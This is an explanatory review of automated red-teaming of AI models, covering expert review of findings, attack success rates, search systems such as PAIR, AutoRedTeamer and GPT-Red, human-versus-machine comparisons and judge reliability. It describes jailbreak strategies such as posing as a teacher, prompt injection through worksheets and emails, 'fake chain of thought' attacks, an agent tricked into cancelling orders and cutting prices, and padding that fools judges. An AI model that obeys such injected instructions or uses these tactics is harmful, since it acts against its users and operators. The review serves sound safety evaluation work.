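# Expert review of automated red-teaming: how human judgement is combined with machine search for weaknesses in AI models

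## What red-teaming is and where the expert reviewer comes in

Red-teaming is the practice of testing a system by attacking it on behalf of the people responsible for it. The name comes from American war games of the early 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for breaking into an organisation's networks at its request. AI developers now attack their own models before release to fix weaknesses before someone else finds them. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the practice as the structured use of people or AI to explore the risks of a new system. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and concluded that basic questions about what the term covers remained open. They warned that firms and regulators who present red-teaming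 as a cure for every risk come close to "security theater".

Much of red-teaming is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that 190 were automated and 38 were manual. In an automated search, a program proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better attacks. This can produce far more output than anyone can read, but someone still has to explain what the search found.

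### A worked example

A hypothetical company has built a homework tutor for schools. The tutor may explain, give hints and correct mistakes, but the company has trained it to refuse to give finished answers to assigned exercises. Before release, an automated search makes 10,000 attempts to get finished answers from the tutor, and a judge flags 400 of them as successes. A reviewer receives the list on Monday and must tell the release team by Friday which entries are real weaknesses.

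The target is the tutor, together with any filters around it. An attack attempt is one input or conversation with the target, plus its result. The judge is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, here 400 / 10,000, or 4%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines ASR in much the same way. It cautions that the figure may change from one session to the next, so a benchmark needs repeated runs, and that it can mislead when the attacks have nothing to do with what the application is for. ASR also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per goal. If the 10,000 attempts pursued 200 goals, each a particular exercise, and at least one attempt succeeded on 50 of them,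 the ASR per goal would be 25%.

The reviewer finds that the judge was wrong in 130 of the 400 cases, mostly because the tutor had solved a similar exercise to show the method, which the company allows. That leaves 270 successes but far fewer distinct weaknesses, because in 200 of them the attacker uses the same approach, posing in different words as a teacher who needs an answer key. An attack strategy is an approach like this one, which many attempts share and an attacker can reuse for other goals. Each of the 200 inputs is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. If one version of the teacher's message works for algebra, history and chemistry, it is a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works for many forbidden requests in a domain.

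In another 35 successes, the pupil asks for nothing improper, but an uploaded worksheet contains an instruction to the tutor, and the tutor follows it. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker diverts a model from its user's task by placing an instruction in material the model reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses a more serious hypothetical case to illustrate how Microsoft's red team analyses an attack. A scammer sends a user an email containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant that summarises the user's emails then shows the user a malicious link. The team's scheme for recording such a case separates the actor (the scammer), the technique (the injection), the weakness (language models often fail to tell a system's instructions from a user's data) and the impact, which might be stolen data or malware. The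 log of an automated search contains only the technique and the output, so somebody has to work out the weakness and the impact.

The last 35 successes fall into three small groups, so the reviewer writes up five findings. A finding is a reviewed claim that the target has a particular weakness, with the evidence for it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what OpenAI commonly asks a red teamer to document: the prompt and output or the whole conversation, the category, a risk level on some fixed scale, and notes on how the red teamer arrived at that level. Without the notes, a second reader can't tell why a case is "high" and not "medium".

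### Three jobs behind "human in the loop"

Descriptions of automated red-teaming often promise a human in the loop. The phrase blurs three jobs.

People do three jobs in red-teaming. The first is attacking by hand, where a person writes inputs, watches the target's replies and tries again. The second is labelling single outputs, where a person decides whether a reply breaks a rule. The third is assessing strategies, where a reviewer reads many attempts together and asks what they have in common, who could use the approach, what it would lead to, and whether it would work for goals the search never tried. If the target is an AI tutor, a clever pupil could do the attacking and a classroom assistant with a rulebook could do the labelling, but assessing strategies takes someone who knows both how pupils cheat and how the tutor works.

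Most published accounts concentrate on attacking and labelling. Feffer and colleagues found that people mainly prompted the system and evaluated its output, and Ahmad and colleagues name the same two contributions. Assessment appears under other names. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) divide an audit (their broader term) into six activities. An AI agent works alone only when grouping findings from many sessions. An agent proposes and a person decides when exploring possible attacks, spotting candidate failures and writing reports. People work without an agent's help when inspecting the target's replies as the conversation unfolds and when making the final review of which failures matter. Park and colleagues based this allocation on earlier research and 15 consultations with three practitioners from online commerce. They present it as one possible design,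 and it does not show that a machine could never do the final review.

Their experiment shows how little human involvement can mean. Seventy-one people attacked a shopping assistant with and without help from an AI agent. With help, the mean success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they frequently accepted the agent's verdicts and draft reports with little change, so although a human was involved throughout, much of the labelling consisted of approving the agent's work.

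Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, argue that as automation takes over running attacks, human experts will shift to deciding what to probe, how to interpret findings and what risk is acceptable. They work for Dreadnode, a company that builds tools for automating attacks, so they have a reason to favour this division of work. In a Microsoft paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work similarly, and list setting priorities, designing attacks on whole systems and defining new kinds of harm as tasks for human judgement. Dheekonda also co-wrote that paper, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

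The people who write the red-teaming instructions also influence what the reviewer will see, before the search begins. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each to the same attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks on five targets. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with lower ones. Because the original texts differed in several ways at once, the experiment cannot cleanly isolate the cause.

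### Who does the assessing

"Expert strategist" is a convenient description, not an established job title, for a reviewer who judges the attack strategy and its consequences as well as individual outputs. In practice, security testers, scientists from the relevant field and policy specialists share the work.

Security testers know which attacks real adversaries use, and scientists can tell whether a model's answer would be of practical use to anyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that a language model judges simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cyber security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations they had to bring in subject experts to assess content that neither they nor a model could. The right mix of experts depends on the model being tested. Ahmad and colleagues recount that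 for GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cyber security and signs of autonomous or power-seeking behaviour, while for the image generator DALL·E 3 it looked more for people who knew about misinformation and bias.

Policy specialists decide whether the behaviour breaks the rules, which neither of the others can do. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff must work out which examples an existing policy covers and whether to write a new policy for the rest. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. This is both a fraud risk and a product defect, and which one a reviewer notices first affects who gets the report.

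Someone called a "red teamer" may do any of these jobs. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), two people from outsourcing firms described their work as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while employees of technology companies described more interpretive work, closer to evaluation. Two people are weak evidence about the whole field, but the difference is a reason to ask what a developer means when it reports that experts took part.

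### The quality of a set of findings

By Friday the reviewer has five findings. Whether they are any good depends on four things: precision, coverage, severity and usefulness for repair.

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. Suppose the engineers confirm four of the five and cannot reproduce the other. Precision is 4/5, or 80%. Coverage is the share of real weaknesses that the reviewer reported. If the tutor has ten weaknesses in all, coverage is 4/10, or 40%. Srivastava and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to single responses in a red-teaming exercise, with true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

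precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In statistics, coverage is usually called recall. It is harder to compute than precision. Anyone with time can compute precision by rechecking the five reports, but recall also requires the total number of weaknesses. The example sets that total at ten, but in practice nobody knows it, because it includes the weaknesses that nobody found.

A reviewer can also score high on precision and poorly on coverage, or the reverse. A reviewer who reported only the teacher's pose would have perfect precision but 10% coverage. One who forwarded all 400 flagged attempts would keep everything the judge had caught, but the engineers would then have to do the review themselves.

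Teams cannot achieve true coverage, so they settle for a record of what they tested. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted such a record more than another summary of failures. They asked what the audit had covered, how it had produced each finding, and whether they could rerun a successful attack after a fix. The researchers' dashboard therefore lists failed attempts beside successful ones, so that users can distinguish three successes in five tries from three in five thousand.

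Severity is how much harm a weakness would cause where people use the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They also think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it out. By that reasoning, the worksheet injection may deserve a higher place on the tutor's list than the teacher's pose, despite having 35 successes against 200, because it would affect a pupil who has done nothing wrong. The counts mostly reflect where the search was concentrated and are a poor guide to what will happen in schools.

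A finding is useful for repair if someone else can act on it. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes, so a finding has to make sense to engineers who were not there. Findings that describe a strategy tend to be more useful to them than lists of inputs. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red teamers working on OpenAI's DALL·E image generators identified a category of requests, "visual synonyms", that got past the defences against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. If the red teamers had handed over a few dozen prompts without explaining what connected them, OpenAI could have blocked every one and still left other requests of the same kind working.

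### From hand attacks to automated search

In 2022 people still wrote many of the attacks. OpenAI brought in outside experts to test DALL·E 2 early that year. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its own language models with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Feffer and colleagues class the attackers in that project as crowd workers, between 100 and 999 of them, in sessions of less than an hour. The project compared four types of model at three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no such trend. Citing the same project, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) that crowd workers tend to fall back on templates, which add many attacks but little coverage. They add that human labour is expensive, which limits the number and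 variety of tests.

In the same year, researchers began using language models as attackers, notably in work by Ethan Perez and others that Ahmad and colleagues cite as an example of significant progress. Purpura and colleagues describe a loop that many later systems share, in which one model drafts an attack, the target replies, an evaluator scores the exchange, and the attacker uses the score to write the next draft. In November 2024 OpenAI described how it combined human and automated red-teaming. People contributed diverse issues and attacks, and automation generated examples in bulk. OpenAI found that the automated attackers often repeated known strategies or else produced novel attacks that did not work. It proposed training the attacking model with a reward for success and a further reward for differing from its own earlier attempts. OpenAI's assessment predates newer automated attackers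 such as GPT-Red and should not be read as describing what automated search can do in 2026.

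## How automated search produces attack strategies, and how it compares with human attackers

The automated attackers that OpenAI described in 2024 tended to repeat themselves. Their successors are much stronger but still tend to return many versions of a few ideas, because of how the search works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as a four-step loop: propose, score, select and update.

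### The loop and what a reviewer gets from it

In the proposing step, the program writes candidate attacks. Some methods use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. These methods are slow and need access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient method, runs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a string of only 20 tokens (word fragments). They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, for example by having a language model write or rewrite each candidate. Attacks written this way are also easier to review, because a person can usually recognise the approach behind a message written in sentences but not behind an optimised string of characters.

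The program then sends each candidate to the target, and a judge scores the result. A yes-or-no score gives the search little information, so many systems use finer signals, such as a filter's confidence that the input was malicious. Prompt injection is harder to score than jailbreaking because the attacker may want almost anything, from stealing data to changing the language of a reply. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no single grader covers such a range of goals. The reviewer receives the judge's verdict on every attempt, and some of those verdicts are wrong.

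In the selection step, the program keeps the best-scoring candidates and drops the rest. If the team saves the dropped candidates, a reviewer can use them to see which approaches the target resists.

Finally, the program uses the surviving attacks to change what it proposes next. It can store that change in the running conversation, in a library of strategies, or in the attacking model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The storage location determines what a reviewer can inspect. A transcript shows each revision, and a library lists strategies with their success rates. Nobody can read strategies from weights, so a reviewer has to infer them from the attacks the trained model writes.

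The loop would explain why 200 of the 270 real successes in the homework tutor example used the teacher's pose. Suppose the first round tries ten approaches and only the pose gets a partial answer. The search keeps the pose, writes ten variations on it, keeps the best of those, and after a few rounds proposes little else. The success rate goes up, as the designers wanted, but the score doesn't reward finding a second strategy.

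### An attacker that revises its attempts

The simplest design uses a language model with no special training in attack. The model follows the draft-and-score loop that Purpura and colleagues describe, with the whole exchange in its context. PAIR, which Patrick Chao and others published in 2023, works this way. TAP, from the same year, follows several branching lines of revision at once.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much it helps an automated attacker to revise its attacks. The attacker, a model without the usual training to refuse, had a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series target. It used them either on independent attempts or on successive attempts, each building on the replies so far. For the same number of queries, revision succeeded on a larger share of the test cases, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

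Branching takes many more model calls. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. PAIR and TAP, which branches, both succeeded on 60% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, but PAIR needed 26 model calls per case and TAP needed 762. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither succeeded on more than 5% of requests.

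An attacker of this kind quickly settles on a narrow range of approaches. Everything it has written stays in its context, so an approach that partly worked shapes the next attempt, and there is no reason to keep searching once an attempt fully succeeds. A run on another goal starts with the same model and the same tendencies, so it will probably open with the same approach. As a result, ten thousand separate runs may contain only a handful of strategies.

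### A library of strategies: AutoRedTeamer

AutoRedTeamer, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, carries experience over from one goal to the next. One of its two agents maintains a library of attack methods, and the other attacks.

The library agent searches an academic database for papers on jailbreaking from the past year. It scores each paper on how novel the method is, how much it differs from those already in the library, and how well it reportedly works. It turns the promising methods into code and tries new combinations of their ideas. It then tests each new method on part of HarmBench and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. Methods that pass are added to the library with their initial success rates.

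The attacking agent starts from a broad risk, such as hate speech, or from a specific request, which it breaks down into scenarios. It then writes test cases and chooses methods from the library to apply to them. A judge decides whether the target's reply was harmful, and a separate step checks whether the test case still concerns the original risk. A memory records each method's success rate, the number of queries it needs and how often the agent has used it. The agent consults this record before choosing methods again.

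On Llama-3.1-70B, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests with 14 calls per case, against 67% for the best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 28%. Fixed templates by Pliny, a well-known human jailbreaker, came second there with 14%, ahead of all four rival search methods. Zhou and colleagues claim higher success at lower cost on every model, but their table shows AutoDAN-Turbo ahead on GPT-4o, by 76% to 69%, and tied on another model. All of these target models are now old, so the design is of more interest than the scores.

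Using a memory of past success to choose methods favours those that succeeded early, because methods with good records get used more and untried ones have no record. The 30% threshold also disadvantages approaches that rarely succeed, although a release team might care a great deal about one that works 2% of the time and yields something dangerous. Zhou and colleagues say they maximise the success rate first and prefer broader coverage only between methods with similar rates. They report that their test cases match the diversity of human-curated benchmarks across 314 categories of risk, but this is diversity of subject matter, and an attacker could cover all 314 categories with a single strategy.

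### An attacker trained against moving targets: GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI had already used this method to train an attacker that probed its browser agent, described in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red and its targets, or defenders, trained at the same time, an arrangement called self-play.

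Wallace and colleagues describe a round of self-play that begins with a task for the defender, such as answering a question from web pages. The program chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender within a limited number of queries, often seeing the defender's full response and the probabilities it assigned to its words. GPT-Red then submits one final attack, and only that one counts. If the attack breaks the rules, for instance by altering something an outsider could not reach, the reward is zero. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task, and training then updates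 both models.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. One strategy that emerged late in training was the "fake chain of thought", text that imitates the target's reasoning so that the target mistakes the attacker's conclusions for its own. GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

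In preliminary experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Once an attack works, training rewards that attack and similar ones. Self-play partly counteracts this, because the defender learns to resist and the attacker has to find something else. OpenAI also added many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would beat them all. In a trial with nine fixed defenders, attacks that an early version of the attacker found against one defender did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

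Before a release, however, the target model doesn't change. GPT-Red no longer has to move from one strategy to the next, because its most reliable attack can keep working. Wallace and colleagues found that its attacks were very diverse, even within one scenario, and that they could steer it towards other strategies with examples or general guidance. But they judged this diversity by reading the attacks and don't report how many distinct strategies it used.

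OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), fake chains of thought had succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. Because GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, its resistance to them is weak evidence of how well it would resist attackers who use other methods. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by excluding whole classes of attack and task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in those classes, which is an improvement but well below its results on the kinds it trained on.

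### Comparisons with human attackers

The earliest of the main comparisons favours people by a wide margin. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues set experienced red-teamers and six automated attacks against a small Llama model with four defences. People could hold a conversation with the model, while each program had to succeed in a single turn. The team collected 537 successful human jailbreaks. The abstract reports success rates above 70% for people and in single digits for programs, but the full results vary more. On one defence people reached only 52%, and on another the six programs together reached 68%. On all three defences where the team ran both human and automated attacks, people still did better, by 20 to 65 percentage points.

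Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively broke every case, while an automated search broke 69% of them.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The people had entered a public prompt-injection competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), and OpenAI built a replica of it for GPT-Red. Each scenario specified the user's task, the place for the injection and the harmful action. In most scenarios in the original competition, an attack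 succeeded only if the agent performed the action without giving the user any hint of it.

A smaller comparison also favours automation. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 3.9 times the discovery rate of manual red-teaming for the same number of queries, on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The effort involved may still differ, since a person may think for ten minutes before sending a query.

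The three larger comparisons differ in almost every condition:

| | Li and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Jailbreaks, over several turns for people | Attacks on published defences | Single-turn prompt injection |
| Target | Llama-3-8B with added defences | A subset of defended systems | GPT-5.1 |
| People | Up to three experienced red-teamers per request, 30 minutes each | Over 500 competition entrants, counted collectively | Competition entrants; 464 people shared 13 models and a $40,000 prize pool |
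| Automated attacker | Six methods at default settings | One evolutionary search | GPT-Red, with practice against the target |
| Judge | Human reviewers and GPT-4o | Benchmark scoring, with manual checks | In the original competition, mostly a program check plus a language model |
| Who ran it | Scale AI and UC Berkeley | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | Gray Swan AI for people, OpenAI for GPT-Red |
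| Success, people against automation | 52–88% against 8–68% on three defences | 100% against 69% | 13% against 84% |

### Whether the results conflict

OpenAI's 13% figure for human attackers is hard to interpret. The announcement presents 84% and 13% as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as an average attack success rate. The competition data do not fit the first description. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark contains 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 faced at most 37 scenarios, so the human share would be at least 35%.

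The 13% figure also doesn't match the success rate across all human attempts, which was no higher than 8.5% for any model in the competition. It is close to the 12.8% success rate (8,648 of 67,634) of attacks that entrants chose to submit for judging, but that may be a coincidence because the 12.8% covers all 13 models. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the human result. GPT-Red's lead is large on any of these readings, but 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that people broke.

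A group of human attackers can also look much stronger when its successes are pooled than when they are averaged. Nasr and colleagues pooled them, counting a case as broken if any participant broke it. An average over entrants or submissions includes the weak ones, and in Dziemian and colleagues' competition the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

The human entrants and GPT-Red also divided their effort differently. Entrants could move freely between models and scenarios, and GPT-5.1, which was added only in the second wave, received the fewest attempts. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on the scenarios one by one. Wallace and colleagues also ran ordinary GPT-5.5 on them. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human entrants when it had a single attack and no chance to test it. It did much better when it could test attacks on the target first. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from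 repeated testing, which people could also do, but far more slowly.

The older results describe weaker programs. Li and colleagues used default settings and a single turn, and Nasr and colleagues' search had no training comparable to GPT-Red's. Two OpenAI researchers, Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao, co-wrote both the 2025 paper that found people ahead and the 2026 paper that found GPT-Red ahead, so the differing results don't come from entirely separate groups. There are commercial interests on both sides. Scale AI carries out red-teaming for clients with human attackers, and OpenAI built GPT-Red, its target and the replica.

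These results do not contradict each other. The best automated attacker of mid-2026 seems to find more working attacks than a crowd of people when the task is a single-turn prompt injection with a fixed goal and a result that a program can check. Li and colleagues' finding about long conversations has not yet had a comparable test, because GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

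Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newer model, resisted all the recorded human attacks from the competition except one that the judge had misgraded. This does not settle the matter either, because the recorded attacks could not be revised in response to the model. People who could study GPT-5.6 and revise their attacks would be a much harder test. Nasr and colleagues tested one defence that had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and their adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

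### Finding more and finding something different

Success rates measure how many scenarios each attacker breaks, but not whether they break the same ones. Suppose GPT-Red broke 84 of 100 scenarios and people broke 13. Those 13 might all be among GPT-Red's 84, in which case adding people would gain nothing, or all be among the 16 it failed to break, in which case the two together would break 97. The published rates are compatible with both. Even if GPT-Red broke every scenario that people did, people might have used different strategies, so a developer that blocked GPT-Red's strategy could leave the model open to another.

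The scenarios also limit what a comparison can reveal. In the competition and its replica, the user's task, the point of entry and the harm were chosen in advance, so neither side could earn credit for noticing a danger that the organisers had missed. Wallace and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that people and programs find different weaknesses. Of two defences they tested, one called Cygnet held up better against automated attacks, but people broke it in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the other defence. The comparison is rough because the automated figures for Cygnet came from its developers' paper. The team also found that programs had more trouble than people with some kinds of request, including harassment and bullying.

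Attackers may need knowledge of the subject as well as skill in attacking. In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked their red-teamers to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled within the 30-minute limit, so the researchers removed the limit and let them work for 240 hours in total. They succeeded on 51% of the questions, twice the rate of the six programs combined, but the researchers suspected that highly technical material would require attackers with training in the field. None of these comparisons measures what such experts would add by assessing strategies that a program had found.

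Human attackers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found that one entrant had written 63 almost identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation and worked in 21 scenarios across nine models. People competing for a prize are rewarded for reusing what works, much as a search program is. People and search programs also use some of the same strategies. The fake chain of thought, which Wallace and colleagues present as GPT-Red's independent discovery, had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the human competition.

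A better comparison would sort both sets of attacks by strategy. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to label the human attacks, grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and then used another model and a manual check to reduce these to 27 strategies. Applying the same procedure to GPT-Red's attacks would show which strategies only one side used and which scenarios only those strategies could break. A success rate cannot show this because it counts the two-hundredth version of the teacher's pose the same as the first use of a new strategy.

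## When an attack counts as a success

Every success rate depends on deciding which attempts succeeded. That decision requires a criterion, which defines what output counts as harmful, and a measurement of whether a particular output meets it. For the homework tutor, the criterion is a finished answer to an assigned exercise, and the judge reads each reply to check whether it contains one.

The criterion for success and the judge's measurement can each fail while the other is sound. Suppose the tutor gives a pupil every step of a solution except the last line. Even if the judge reads the reply perfectly, nobody can say whether the attempt succeeded until the company decides whether an incomplete solution counts as an answer. If the company has decided, but the judge flags a refusal as a success because it contains the word "answer", the measurement is wrong even though the criterion is sound.

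*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out this distinction formally. It uses *s* for the true criterion, pictured as an expert ruling on whether a reply breaks the policy, and *J* for the judge that stands in for it. A success rate is calculated with *J*, but people use it to draw conclusions about *s*. A precise criterion can still be useless. The paper's deliberately absurd example counts every reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which any program could detect without error but which has nothing to do with safety.

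### Where the criterion comes from

Most research teams use someone else's criterion for a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that did the judging, and 23 gave none, with some overlap between the groups. A team that reuses a judge also adopts its criterion, often without stating what it is.

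A criterion may test whether the model did what was requested or whether the output could cause harm, and Wan and colleagues separate the two. If the tutor gives a pupil a complete but wrong answer, it has complied, though the pupil gains little. The simplest judges look for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count every other reply as a success. Others try to assess the harm. In one of the team's cases, a small Meta model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as parody. The judges were applying different criteria, so a more accurate judge would not resolve the disagreement.

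The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they concluded that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly allowed. When a model answers requests like these, the success rate rises even though the attack hasn't exposed a weakness.

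### Same replies, different verdicts

Wan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran two attacks on two small Llama models with 520 harmful requests, which gave 2,080 replies, and passed the same replies to eight judges. The first author labelled the 1,040 replies from one attack. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Llama-3 looked safer when judged by the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to judge such replies, which put the rates at 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, but less safe when judged by OpenAI's moderation tool, which put them at 3.5% and 7.7%.

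The two judges made different mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 labelled successes, nearly all of them misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the annotator had rejected, and 32 of these were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The reversal is less striking than it sounds, because the HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the other six judges scored the two models within one percentage point of each other. The study also used only one annotator, one collection of English requests and two old models.

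Even with a single judge, the success rate can change with the score required for success. One judge in the study scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, found much larger differences in Garak, an open-source program that runs ready-made attacks on a model. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 categories of attack. They then compared the verdicts of Garak's own judges, which are mostly text-matching rules, with those of Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them.

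To find out which verdicts were right, the team used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1 agreed with the reference on 89% of replies and Garak's own judges agreed with it on 72%, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. The team reports that a success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, because the figure is the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and the reference disagreed, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The reference is also a weak point, because the only human check on it was 200 labels by the first author, of which it matched 93%.

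*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority view as correct. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of its flags were right. Three small general-purpose models, working from a short rubric, mostly erred by missing harmful replies. They caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of them, though between 81% and 94% of their flags were right. Gao could also make these small models reverse correct verdicts by surrounding the unchanged harmful content with harmless text. The classifier resisted this, but a search that used its internals defeated it in 21 of 30 cases.

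Gao did not tune the rubric and tested no leading commercial model, so the low catch rates are weak evidence about the judges a large developer would use. The classifier also had an advantage, because the 596 replies come from its own validation set. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that they tracked the classifier's accuracy on that set while training it.

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even if its overall accuracy is the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a short formula, where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags:

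expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second. A developer who compares a model before and after a fix faces the same problem, since the fix may change how the model words its refusals and therefore which mistakes the judge makes.

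### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the company trains the tutor to resist attackers who pose as a teacher, then retests it with another 10,000 attempts and a cheaper judge. This time 100 attempts truly succeed. The judge correctly flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Failed | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
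| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged attempts are real successes, so the judge's precision is 14%. The measured success rate is 5.75%, while the true rate is 1%. The judge is right about 9,485 of the 10,000 attempts, and that 94.9% accuracy would look high in a report, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

Failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the failures produces many false flags. If 1,000 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have made 800 correct flags and 450 false ones. As the target becomes safer, each flag is less likely to be correct.

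*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a real case in which a red-teaming program reported a large number of jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that simple text-matching judges catch about 90% of successful attacks but also flag about 30% of failed ones as successes. If 5% of attempts succeed, these rough figures imply that only about 14% of flagged attempts are real successes.

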